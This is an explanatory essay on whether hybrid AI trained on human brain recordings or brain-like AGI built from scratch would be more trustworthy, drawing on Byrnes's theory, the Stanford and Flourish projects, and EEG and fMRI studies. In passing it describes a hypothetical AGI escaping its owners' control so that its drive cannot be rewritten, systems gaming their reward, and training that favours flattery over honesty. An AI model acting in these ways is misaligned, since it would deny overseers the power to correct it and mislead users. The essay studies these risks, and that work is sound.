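# Hybrid brain models trained on human recordings versus brain-like AGI built from scratch: which would be more trustworthy?

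## What are the two designs, and what would make one trustworthy?

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a proposed computer system that would match people at most intellectual tasks by learning and thinking on the same principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one. Researchers in neuroscience and AI safety have sketched several routes to it, and two of them differ sharply in what they take from people. A *hybrid* would get its knowledge from recordings of human brains and its motives from drives that engineers write as code. For a *from-scratch design*, engineers would copy the brain's learning methods but use no brain recordings. The system would start untrained and learn from artificial data and its own experience, and the engineers would steer it with a scoring rule they choose.

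The case for trusting the hybrid more is that training on human brain data gives a model human values, and that people can read and check drives that engineers have written down. Both claims depend on where in a brain motives come from.

### The brain parts and the learning theory

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes it as many copies of one small repeating unit. In this account, whether a patch of cortex deals with faces or music depends mostly on its inputs and experience, and much less on its cell types.

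The hypothalamus and the brainstem lie deep beneath the cortex. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and reproduction. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing, arousal and many reflexes. Even swallowing requires the brainstem to activate dozens of head muscles in sequence while monitoring breathing, so that food stays out of the airway. These regions also affect what an animal feels and seeks. Chen and Macosko cite rodent experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells produced thirst, itch or nausea, and case reports of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

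Neuromodulators are chemicals, among them dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine, that some neurons release over wide stretches of the brain. They change how whole populations of cells respond and learn. The best-studied case is dopamine. Some dopamine neurons track a *reward-prediction error*, the gap between what an animal expected and what it got, which the theory of reinforcement learning writes as

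δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the animal predicted for its previous situation, V(s′) is the value it predicts for its new one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future value. An unexpected sip of juice produces a positive error. Once a bell reliably precedes the juice, the positive error occurs at the bell instead, and if the juice then doesn't come, the error is negative. A learner that keeps adjusting its predictions by δ gets steadily better at telling good situations from bad.

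The rule that supplies r is the *reward function*. Engineers write it when they build a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and reward. Chen and Macosko's example is the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The program learned all of its strategy from that rule and a great deal of practice. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the system also learns a model of its world. Before acting, it uses the model to simulate where each possible action would lead, then picks the action whose predicted results score best.

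### A brain in two parts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised through 2026) that people learn and plan by a form of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have not yet worked out. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are close to random early in life and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of its circuitry. It sends the learning subsystem the reward signals that shape what gets learned. On this view, squirrels and people both have a cortex that learns, but squirrels end up burying nuts because their steering subsystem rewards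 different things.

(Byrnes's name for what the cortex does is "learning from scratch". The phrase is confusingly close to "from-scratch design". In his sense every human cortex learns from scratch, including those whose activity a hybrid's makers would record.)

This picture has to explain how people come to care about things that no genome could have anticipated. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. The steering subsystem presumably generates the bad feeling, but it has no representation of "colleague" or "scientist" and cannot identify in advance which cortical neurons will come to stand for them. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors solve this problem. Each one starts with connections from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one steering signal,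 such as the one for crying or for goosebumps. Connections that help the prediction persist, and the others weaken. After enough experience, a mere thought about the colleague activates the assessor, and the steering subsystem responds. Byrnes suspects that a brain contains hundreds or thousands of these assessors. Anyone who wants to attach artificial drives to a learned model of the world will need a mechanism that does the same job.

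The most concrete evidence for the division comes from counting cell types. In 2023 several groups published molecular atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort cells by the genes they express. The atlases showed that the variety lies mostly outside the cortex, which the neuroscientist Richard Masland had estimated in the 2000s might hold as many as 1,000 kinds of neuron. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum repeat largely the same types, with modest local changes, while most subdivisions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own types. Chen and Macosko express the contrast as a power law in which the number of cell types in a region with N neurons grows roughly as N raised to an exponent k. They put k below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. Their explanation is that a general-purpose learner grows by adding copies, much as engineers enlarge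 a neural network by adding parameters, while every innate drive or reflex needs its own hardware.

The atlases are solid data, and the explanation fits them well, but it was supplied afterwards. It also doesn't come from an independent party, since Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. The counts come from mice, and they are weaker evidence about motives than one might hope, because a brainstem full of specialised cells for swallowing and breathing would look diverse even if it contributed nothing to what an animal wants. Diversity in the brainstem is also only indirect evidence that the cortex starts out blank.

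Byrnes describes the 90% split as a "hypothesized breakdown" in *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain*, the second post of his series. The Asterisk essay warmly supports the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". Supporters also differ slightly on where the border lies. Chen and Macosko add the pallidum, a forebrain structure, to the steering side, and they leave the thalamus off both lists although the atlases show great diversity there too. Other neuroscientists would object to sorting functions by region at all. Michael Cole, the guest in The Transmitter's *Does cognition happen in brain areas or between them?* (2026), holds that the basic units of brain function are "brain flows". Cole is not replying to Byrnes, but his view is hard to reconcile with a theory that puts the source of motives in one place and the learning in another.

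The disagreement matters for both designs. If Byrnes is right, a model of the cortex alone would capture a person's knowledge but not the source of their motives, and engineers can hope to write a substitute for the missing part. Chen and Macosko even include compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the steering subsystem's innate drives. If motives instead arise from interactions across the whole brain, a good model of cortical activity might capture more of them than Byrnes expects, and a separate module for drives would be a poor imitation of biology.

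### How each design would work

No laboratory has reported a complete hybrid, so any description of one is partly speculative. Building one would begin with recording volunteers' brains while they watch films, listen to speech or carry out tasks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen, which shows fairly well where activity occurs but blurs its timing. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the faint magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in neurons. It times activity to the millisecond but locates it much less precisely than fMRI. Electrodes inside the skull record directly from small groups of cells, but they are usually used only in patients who need surgery anyway.

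Engineers would then train a neural network to predict the recorded activity from what the person saw or heard, adjusting it until its predictions match the measurements as closely as possible. Any such network is a *recording-trained model*. When it serves as the human cortex in a hybrid, it can also be called a *cortical predictor*.

On its own, the cortical predictor does not act. Meta's TRIBE v2 and most other recording-trained models predict what a scanner would show when a person is given a particular stimulus. Such a model may predict very accurately the brain activity of a hungry person looking at bread, but it has no hunger and no output that would count as reaching for the bread. Adding recordings of people making choices would improve its predictions of choices, but would not by itself give the model a stake in them.

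The limits of the instruments are another reason to expect the drives to be missing. Magnetic fields fade with distance, so sensors outside the skull measure the cortex far better than the hypothalamus. fMRI does reach the deep structures, but a cubic millimetre of brain tissue can hold tens of thousands of neurons, and Chen and Macosko note that most cell types in the steering regions are very rare, some with only a few thousand neurons. A scanner would therefore average many different kinds of cell into one number. This is an inference from how the machines work, and better modelling may partly overcome the limitation, but for now the recordings are weakest in the regions where Byrnes locates the source of motives.

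The hybrid would therefore have *drive modules*, explicit pieces of code that stand in for the hypothalamus, brainstem and neuromodulators. Each would take in a description of a situation and return a score for how good or bad it is. To choose an action, the hybrid would use its learned part to predict the state each option would lead to, score those states with the drive modules, and take the option with the best total. This scheme has a gap, because a model that can predict how a brain responds to a film can't necessarily predict what will happen if someone opens a door. The learned part would need training on data from people who act as well as watch, or a separate model of the world beside it. A proposal for an "embodied digital twin" tries to close this gap by giving the simulated brain a simulated body.

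Writing the drives is hard because biological reward often depends on more than the state of the outside world. The Asterisk essay describes young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the remembered song. When the bird sings to a possible mate, the error signals quieten and practice effectively stops. To reproduce that drive, a programmer would have to write code that measures how far each note is from a learned memory and switches off at the right times.

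In the from-scratch design, as Byrnes describes it, programmers write a learning algorithm modelled on the brain's and start it with random parameters. They place it in a simulated or physical environment, where it builds its own model of the world. The source code also contains what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot", which the programmers can fill with anything they like. Some drives may be unavoidable, since he thinks a system that starts out knowing nothing needs something like curiosity to learn much. Human social drives are optional, and no one yet knows how to write them. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one for raising a company's bank balance. The system then acts by model-based planning, choosing whatever its model predicts will score well. It is still "an open problem", in Byrnes's words, what to put in the slot so that the system cares whether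 people live or die.

| | Hybrid | From-scratch design |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain data | fMRI, MEG or electrode recordings | None |
| What the system learns | To predict human brain activity | A model of its world, and which situations lead to reward |
| What it learns from | Recordings of people | Artificial data and its own experience |
| What engineers write by hand | Drive modules | Brain-like learning algorithm and reward function |
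| What chooses the action | Drive modules score the outcomes that the learned part predicts | A planner compares predicted rewards |

A drive module and a reward function do nearly the same job, since both turn a situation into a score, but they are added at different times. In the from-scratch design, the reward function is present from the start and shapes everything the system learns. In a hybrid, engineers add their drives late, to a learned part whose contents formed over decades in people with different drives. Byrnes's theory describes a cortex and a steering subsystem that developed together, so it doesn't guarantee that the parts will work well if they developed separately.

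### The projects nearest to each

The largest effort on the recording side is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be. Each person would contribute about 140 hours, or around nine days of waking life, which is an enormous amount for brain imaging but a very small sample of what someone cares about.

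The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned campaigns, each adding a new domain of mental function to a single model. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Each participant is recorded twice, once in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and once in a wearable MEG helmet. The team's boldest hypothesis is that a model trained to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will represent brain activity more finely than either instrument can measure, at a resolution "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". If it does, blurred deep structures would be less of a worry. The researchers will test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other groups' data. Later recordings will cover movement and decision-making,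 according to *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026), a report in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor.

The Stanford researchers want an instrument for science and medicine, not a hybrid. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), an article in the student newspaper, quotes faculty member Daniel Yamins, who is involved in the project, on a typical question it might address: where would one have to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one? On 11 November the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants. The team has promised to make its data and models freely available to researchers, so someone else could one day use them as the cortical predictor in a hybrid.

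Flourish, a startup founded in 2025, is closer to the from-scratch side. It had raised $500 million by June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Its founders are looking for what they call the brain's "core algorithm". They use electron microscopes to map how neurons connect, an approach called connectomics, and are particularly interested in cortical columns, the small repeating structures of the cortex. They intend to turn what they find into new AI architectures. Flourish therefore uses brain data, but it is looking for the general method by which brains compute, which does not contain any individual's memories or opinions.

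Flourish's stated goal is efficiency. It hopes to run its system on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop uses, and to sell a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) points out that the company has shown no working system that meets these goals and that there may be no single core algorithm to find. In Byrnes's terms, Flourish is working on the learning subsystem. Its pitch does not include the reward function, on which the safety of a from-scratch design would largely depend.

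### Four tests

A design can be trustworthy in one sense but not in another. Four tests cover most of what people mean by the word.

The first is whether the system has acceptable aims, meaning aims that the people it affects could live with. The relevant aims are its *learned values*, the goals it has actually come to pursue. These may differ from what its reward function scores, so an engineer can write an unobjectionable reward function and still get a system that pursues something else.

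Predictable behaviour in new situations is a separate matter, because systems often behave well under the conditions they learned in and strangely outside them. One form of this is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a wrong goal that fit its training cases as well as the right one did. Another is exploiting the score. Chen and Macosko recall an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but earned more points by driving in circles and collecting power-ups. They find a similar weakness in animals. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature, so as the climate warms, the migration no longer matches the food supply. Human appetites for sugar and social approval have led to similar problems. A drive copied faithfully from nature can therefore still go wrong when the surroundings change, and an artificial mind's surroundings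 would be very unlike those in which human drives evolved.

Inspectability is the degree to which an outsider can examine a system and work out its goals before it acts. AlphaZero's reward function is readable and fits on a single line, yet nobody could predict the program's next move from it, because the strategy is encoded in millions of learned parameters. Both brain-like designs would also have a readable part and an opaque part, and the value of the readable part depends on how much of the system's behaviour it determines.

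The last test is correctability, meaning whether people can change the system's aims or switch it off once it is running. Byrnes's imagined AGI with a drive to raise a bank balance would have a motive to escape its owners' control once it was capable enough, because it would earn less if they rewrote the drive. In a hybrid, the code of a drive module would be easy to edit. It is less certain that the edit would change what the whole system does, because the learned part would be trained on recordings of people, who do not usually welcome having their motives rewritten.

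## Would a model trained on human brain recordings inherit human values?

The idea that an artificial mind could inherit human values comes from writing about *whole brain emulation*, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to think emulation safer than other routes to AGI. People have long experience of one another, so they could reason about an emulation's behaviour. Building one would take huge investments in scanning equipment, so outsiders would know about it in advance. And because an emulation derives from a human being, it should have human motives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) finds a flaw in each reason, but adds that an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement.

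A recording-trained model is much cruder than an emulation, but some people extend Bostrom's point about motives to it anyway. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts even coarse software simulations of brains among the systems that would avoid the alignment problem (the problem of giving a powerful AI acceptable aims) altogether. The post gives no argument that a coarse copy keeps the motives of the original. Other authors' proposals contain the materials for one, in four steps:

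1. Brain activity carries information that a person's behaviour does not show.
2. Some of that information is about what the person values.
3. A model that predicts the activity well must represent this information.
4. A model that represents human values will act on them.

### Imitating brains without copying one

*WBE and DRL*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2018), crediting a Reddit commentator, describes a middle ground between training an AI from nothing and scanning one brain neuron by neuron, which are often treated as the only options. An engineer could show the same images to many people, record each person's brain activity, and train a single network to match one person's recordings after another, adjusting it slightly each time. The network would not copy any one person, and Gwern hoped it would learn the general method that each brain carries out in its own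 way. Gwern also suggested using brain activity directly as a reward signal where people struggle to label what they feel, as with moral judgements or a sense of fairness.

Gwern conceded that training networks to imitate brains was not necessarily the best method for any task, and suspected that simpler approaches with more ordinary data usually worked better. Gwern thought the idea still deserved attention because such a network might reach AGI long before anyone completes a brain emulation, but did not claim that it would share human values.

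Mineault and colleagues come closer to that claim with what they call *embodied digital twins*. Researchers would first train a network on recordings of brain activity and behaviour to predict what the brain and body will do next, much as a language model predicts the next word. They would then connect the network to a simulated body in a simulated world, where the body's movements change what the network senses. Further training in the simulation would cover situations missing from the recordings.

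According to the safety argument for twins, many possible systems would behave intelligently, but only a few of them would be safe for people to live with. Requiring a system to match human behaviour rules out some candidates, and requiring it to match human brain activity, a body and perhaps a wiring diagram as well would rule out more. Mineault and colleagues hope that the remaining systems are mostly safe, though they write that the premise "will need careful examination".

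Requiring a model to match brain recordings rules out systems that don't match them, but a system that does could still be dangerous. One of the paper's examples also raises a doubt about how much the brain data would contribute. Researchers trained a network to move a simulated rat's body in imitation of real rats, and the network's activity resembled activity in the rats' movement circuits. If imitating an animal's movements already produces brain-like activity, adding recordings may rule out fewer systems than one would expect.

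### Does brain activity show more than behaviour does?

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) uses B(t) for the activity of a person's brain over time, A(t) for what the person observably does, including what they say and write, and B\*(t) for the available recording, which approximates B(t). Since voluntary actions originate in the brain, A(t) is a projection of B(t) that keeps only some of its information. AI models trained on text and ratings learn only from A(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B\*(t) includes parts of B(t) that never reach A(t), such as hesitation, effort, or the alternatives someone considered before choosing a word.

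Hardly anyone would deny that B(t) exceeds A(t), but the hypothesis is about B\*(t), and a recording can be so noisy that it reveals less about a person than watching them would. Mineault and colleagues compared how much information behaviour and brain recordings provide per second. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across many languages, and one estimate puts the limit for a wide range of overt behaviour at 10 bits per second. Among the brain-reading systems they surveyed, implanted electrodes reached about 13 bits per second when decoding speech, and fMRI about 7 when decoding text. On those figures, asking people what they think would usually reveal more than recording their brains. The comparison is a little unfair to recordings, because it mostly counts messages that people were trying to send. They see a role for brain data where it becomes cheaper per bit than behavioural data,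 or where behaviour can't supply the information at all, and suggest moral judgement, intent and sycophancy as possible targets.

Values could well belong on that list. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it is generally impossible to identify a person's goals robustly from their actions, and that people often don't act as they would want a machine to act. Someone who eats a whole packet of biscuits may have wanted to, or may have wanted to stop and failed. The outcome is the same, but a recording could distinguish the two cases if brain activity related to self-control differs between them.

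*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that brain recordings contain at least simple verdicts. The study used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. Ten volunteers each looked at 130 AI-generated images alongside the prompts used to make them, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best classifier used activity recorded between 2.3 and 0.3 seconds before the press and predicted the answer correctly 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

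So the signal contains the verdict before the finger moves. The study can't show whether it contains anything more, because the researchers trained and scored their classifier on the button presses, so it could only learn what behaviour was about to reveal. They also discarded trials in which a volunteer rated the same image differently a moment later. That was a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removed ambivalent judgements, where a recording would have the best chance of adding something.

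Donoso would also use fMRI to record deeper structures, since EEG covers only the cortex. fMRI could monitor five regions involved in valuation at once. The ventral striatum responds to expected reward. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents the value of different kinds of goods on something like a common scale, and the orbitofrontal cortex tracks the size of rewards and what a person would pay for them. The amygdala helps mark what is emotionally important, and the insula tracks the state of the body. Donoso acknowledges that activity in a region doesn't by itself show which mental process produced it, but decades of experiments have at least narrowed the possibilities.

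All five of these regions belong to Byrnes's learning subsystem, so on his theory scans of them would capture what a person has learned to value but miss the mechanisms that shaped those values. That may be enough to model someone's present opinions. It is less reassuring for a system that will keep learning, because the recordings would contain no information about how a person's values respond to new experience.

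### What a good fit can miss

Even if brain recordings contain a good deal of information about values, a network trained to predict the recordings might learn little of it. The network learns only what reduces its prediction error, and when someone watches a film, much of the predictable brain activity follows the sights and sounds. If value signals made up 1% of the predictable variation, a network that ignored them could achieve 99% of the best possible score. Engineers could address this by giving brain regions involved in valuation extra weight in training.

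They could not deal so easily with facts about motives that leave no trace in the data. A small made-up example shows how that happens. Let y be the activity of one region, and suppose that

y = Wx + Vd

Here x is what the person sees, such as the amount of food in a picture, and W is how strongly the region responds to it. The variable d is the state of a drive such as hunger, and V is how strongly that drive affects the region. In this example, W is 3 and V is 2. Every volunteer eats lunch before the scan, so d is 1 in every session.

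For a picture with x = 2, the true activity is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The network never receives d as an input, so it learns the rule y = 3x + 2 and treats the 2 as a fixed property of the region. Its predictions are perfect, even for new pictures and new volunteers, as long as those volunteers have also had lunch. If a very hungry volunteer with d = 3 sees the same picture, the drive adds 6 and the true activity is 12, but the model still adds 2 and predicts 8.

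More data of the same kind won't help, because a drive with V = 2 and d = 1 produces the same recordings as one with V = 0.5 and d = 4, or as a region that ignores hunger and has a resting activity of 2. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary the drive and measure it. If they know d, two sessions are enough in this noiseless case, since V = (12 − 8) / (3 − 1) = 2.

In real brains, hunger makes food in particular more attractive, so a more realistic equation would multiply the drive by the stimulus, as in y = Wx + Udx. With W = 3 and U = 2, a model fitted at d = 1 would learn that activity rises by 5 for each unit of food. That figure reflects a mild appetite, but the model would apply it at every level of hunger. Donoso cites evidence that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes with a person's current state, and suggests monitoring internal state alongside value signals for similar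 reasons.

The problem is serious for a hybrid, whose engineers would want to turn a drive up or down and have the rest of the system respond. A cortical predictor fitted at one level of hunger has no input for hunger. Long recordings would help somewhat, since a project on the scale of Stanford's will surely catch its volunteers on some tired days and some hungry ones. But if d only wanders between 0.9 and 1.1, its effect on y changes by 0.4, and scanner noise could easily hide that. Extreme states are mostly out of reach. No ethics board would let researchers terrify volunteers for the sake of a training set, and nobody lying in a scanner holds real power over other people, which is the situation in which one would most like to know an AI's values. (Brain injuries and drugs do push human drives a long way from normal, so they are better evidence about such cases.)

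### Predicting a value and having one

A model that represents human values may not act on them. Similarly, a swindler may know exactly what his victims care about without caring about it himself, and that knowledge makes him better at swindling them.

In Zhang and colleagues' image system, the classifier only estimates the probability that the user is satisfied, and a rule written by the researchers makes the system use that estimate to please the user. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, another model rewrites the prompt and the system generates a new image, up to a set number of attempts. On average, users reported greater satisfaction than under the baseline settings. If the rule were reversed, the system would discard every image the user seemed to like, even though the classifier would be just as accurate and contain just as much information about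 human preferences.

In a hybrid, the drive modules serve as that rule. The cortical predictor might accurately predict that a plan would horrify people, but the system would avoid the plan only if some drive module scored people's horror as bad.

The swindler objection to inheritance has much less force against a system that does what it predicts a person would do. If a network predicts an honest person's next word and then outputs it, the result is honest speech, without a separate module for honesty. Mineault and colleagues treat large language models as evidence that imitating human behaviour, followed by fine-tuning, can produce capable systems. An embodied digital twin would extend this imitation from words to movements.

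Even so, a twin's imitation will be least reliable in situations that the recordings don't cover. Mineault and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with extra training in simulation, which may include reinforcement learning. If it does, the twin's behaviour would also reflect a reward function chosen by the engineers, a choice that inheriting human values was supposed to make unnecessary. The reply therefore doesn't show that the hybrid would inherit human values, because the action that scores best may not be the one a human would have taken.

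Representations of feeling can affect behaviour when they are part of a system that acts. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by the AI company Anthropic in which removing features for emotion concepts from a language model changed the model's behaviour. This doesn't establish that the features push the model towards what a person with those emotions would want.

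Donoso's own proposal doesn't assume that representing values is enough. It adds a training step to turn the brain signal into something the system pursues. The starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate an AI model's answers and further training favours the kind they rated highly. Donoso's version, *reinforcement learning from human brain*, would also record the raters' brains. Training would then adjust the model to maximise

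J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α B_val(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

In this formula, x is a request, y is the model's answer, and E is an average over many requests and answers. The term r(x, y) is a score learned from people's stated ratings, and B_val(x, y) is a number derived from activity in the brain's valuation regions as someone considers the answer. The last term compares how likely the new model π_θ and a reference model π_ref are to give the answer, and penalizes large departures from the reference model. Engineers set α, the weight on the brain signal, and β, the weight on this penalty.

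The choice of α can determine whether training favours honesty or flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest but unwelcome answer has r = 2.0 and B_val = 0.5, and a flattering one has r = 1.6 and B_val = 1.5. Leaving the drift penalty aside, with α = 0.2 the totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so training favours the honest answer. With α = 1 they are 2.5 and 3.1, so it favours the flattering one. The engineers can't determine the right α from brain recordings. They have to decide how much a pleasant reaction should count against a considered rating, which is a value judgement.

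Donoso counts it as an advantage that some valuation signals are automatic, which makes them somewhat objective. This may be a drawback for inheriting values. The biscuit eater's brain presumably responds to the next biscuit even if he has resolved to stop, and most people would say that his resolution is the better guide to his values. A system trained on the automatic signal could end up serving people's cravings at the expense of the aims they would endorse. Donoso's wider list of signals includes self-control and confidence, which might help separate cravings from endorsed aims, but the formula uses a single number.

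Training also generates far more answers than people could read in a scanner, so Donoso allows for a second model that predicts the brain signal for answers no human has seen. The reward would then depend on a prediction of what would please a brain. A system that optimises hard for that reward may exploit errors in the prediction, much as the boat-racing program exploited the power-ups.

A model trained on human brain recordings might still inherit something weaker than values: a *human prior*, or a human-like tendency to group cases and generalise from them. A drive module that penalises cruelty needs something in the learned part of the system that corresponds to cruelty, with roughly the boundaries people give it. A cortical predictor might supply this. The drive would then attach to a concept that people share, which could make a hybrid's behaviour in new situations less strange. Engineers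 would still have to decide which concepts the drives should favour and find those concepts inside the network.

### Whose values would the recordings contain?

Donoso suggests that brain data might give access to "universal mechanisms of human cognition", and so help correct the social and cultural biases of text. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's theory, in which a recording of an adult cortex largely captures what one person learned from their family, language and society. A model trained on such recordings may be human-like mainly in that it resembles the volunteers who were recorded.

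The recordings come from few people. Zhang and colleagues had ten volunteers, all young adults, and the Stanford project plans to recruit about 100 people. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a small number of people for tens or hundreds of hours each, because the data are otherwise too noisy to work with. Donoso points to experiments that improved models with recordings from only six or eight people. Small groups are reasonable on a limited budget, but they would be a poor sample of humanity's values. Donoso also expects the cost of scanning to concentrate the work in richer regions.

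Gwern's method of averaging over many brains would remove individual quirks and keep what the brains have in common. In Byrnes's view, much of what all cortices share is a learning algorithm, which contains no morality. Individual recordings contain more definite moral views, but those are the views of particular people. The average would contain shared values only if people in different places learn many of the same ones.

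It is plausible that some human values are universal. If Byrnes is right that similar innate drives train every human cortex, people everywhere will learn to dislike pain and to care about at least some of those around them, and traces of this should appear in anyone's recordings. Researchers could test this by recording people from many cultures and seeing which value signals they share. One could also argue that a hybrid needs learned values, because a newborn's morals would not be enough, and the values a hundred ordinary volunteers have learned might be much better than nothing. On this view, a hybrid could inherit human values, but they would not have to be universal.

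### Are people safe enough to copy?

Mineault and colleagues object to their own programme on the grounds that human beings fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Copying an unusually virtuous person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't solve the problem, they argue, because even identical twins can turn out very differently when their lives differ. Bostrom's point about inherited motives has the same weakness, because human motives include aggression and the desire for power.

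Their answer is that engineers should copy only the properties that make people safe, such as robust perception, the capacity to cooperate and the ability to understand other minds. This works best for properties that researchers can isolate and test. They can test robust perception, for example, by distorting an image and checking whether the model still recognises what it shows. Social abilities are much harder to sort into good and bad, because the same skill that lets someone notice a colleague's distress also lets a bully find the most hurtful remark.

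In the original argument, human data would bring acceptable values with it, so engineers would not have to specify them. But engineers who choose which human traits to copy need their own standard of good and bad traits, and the safety of the result depends on that standard and on their skill in separating the traits. They might still do better than engineers who start with nothing human, and Mineault and colleagues ask only that the approach be safer than the alternatives. However, people behave relatively well partly because they live among equals, under laws, and can't work at a thousand times normal speed. A system that inherited human motives would not automatically inherit those limits.

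### Is text a cheaper source?

Language models have already been trained on an enormous record of what people praise, condemn, want and regret. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, doubts that even a complete emulation would reveal much about human values that researchers couldn't learn more cheaply from living people and language models.

Radwan and colleagues' experiments support this, at least for the simplest part of valuation. They wrote nine short stories, each evoking a different emotion, generated 50 paraphrases of each, and fed them to the language model Qwen3-4B. They then averaged the model's internal activity for each emotion, which gave nine points. The direction along which these points varied most ran roughly from bad to good. Using EEG recordings of 123 people watching 28 emotional videos, the researchers predicted where each video fell on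 this good–bad scale, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.87 when they used a version of the scale from a second model, trained on images and captions. The text-trained model had evidently learned something close to the good–bad dimension in people's brain activity.

The researchers next tried 25 methods of training networks that read emotions from EEG to match the language model's scale more closely. None improved accuracy, and 16 significantly reduced it. Their explanation is that the networks had already learned the good–bad direction from the emotion labels alone, so the scale had nothing to add. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for the main result. Networks that matched the scale more closely were more accurate, but about 6% of randomly chosen directions showed at least as strong a relationship.

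The result suggests that the easiest value signal to find in a brain recording is one that text already provides. Recordings may still contain subtler signals that text lacks. The EEG analysis pooled 123 people and reduced each video to one number, which would hide most of what distinguishes one person's values from another's. The teaching also went from text to brain data, so its failure is weak evidence about whether brain data could teach a language model.

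Cost is a weaker objection to recording-trained models than to emulations. The memo estimates that running a single emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A recording-trained model is an ordinary neural network, and Donoso argues that adding EEG caps would only marginally raise the cost of the rating sessions AI companies already pay for. fMRI would cost more, but it would measure activity in the deeper valuation regions.

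A model trained on text can also learn about human values without pursuing them. Language models are trained on more moral argument than any person could read, yet developers still train them further to make them act on it, and Donoso describes them as imperfectly aligned even after that. If representing human values were enough to make a system pursue them, training on text should already have produced models that do, and it is hard to see why representations learned from brain scans would be different.

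Brain data could still be worth using if it predicted people's considered moral judgements better than their words and ratings do. To show this, someone would have to give one model the text and ratings, give another the recordings as well, and compare the two on dilemmas neither had seen. Mineault and colleagues know of one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI from people making moral decisions. The researchers who tried it found no benefit, possibly because there was too little data.

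## What has training on brain recordings changed in practice?

Most people who train networks on brain recordings want to predict brain activity or improve how a model handles speech and images. They have had clear success with prediction, and some success in making models learn faster and capture meaning better. Only a few experiments have studied anything close to values.

### Predicting brain activity

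The best-known recent model of this kind is TRIBE v2, which Meta published in March 2026 (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). It uses three existing AI models, one each for text, sound and video, to turn a film into lists of numbers. These models' parameters stay fixed during training. Another network takes in 100 seconds of these numbers at a time and learns to predict the fMRI signal at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. A final layer adapts the prediction to a particular person.

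Only the later stages of TRIBE v2 are trained on brain data. Its representation of a sentence's meaning comes from Llama 3.2, a language model trained on text, and the later stages learn to translate that representation into a scanner signal. A hybrid that used TRIBE v2 as its cortical predictor would therefore get most of its concepts from ordinary AI models.

Meta's headline figures, over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, include both training and test data. The model trained on 451.6 hours from 25 people, and the other 695 people supplied the test data. Almost 60% of the training hours came from four volunteers, who watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films.

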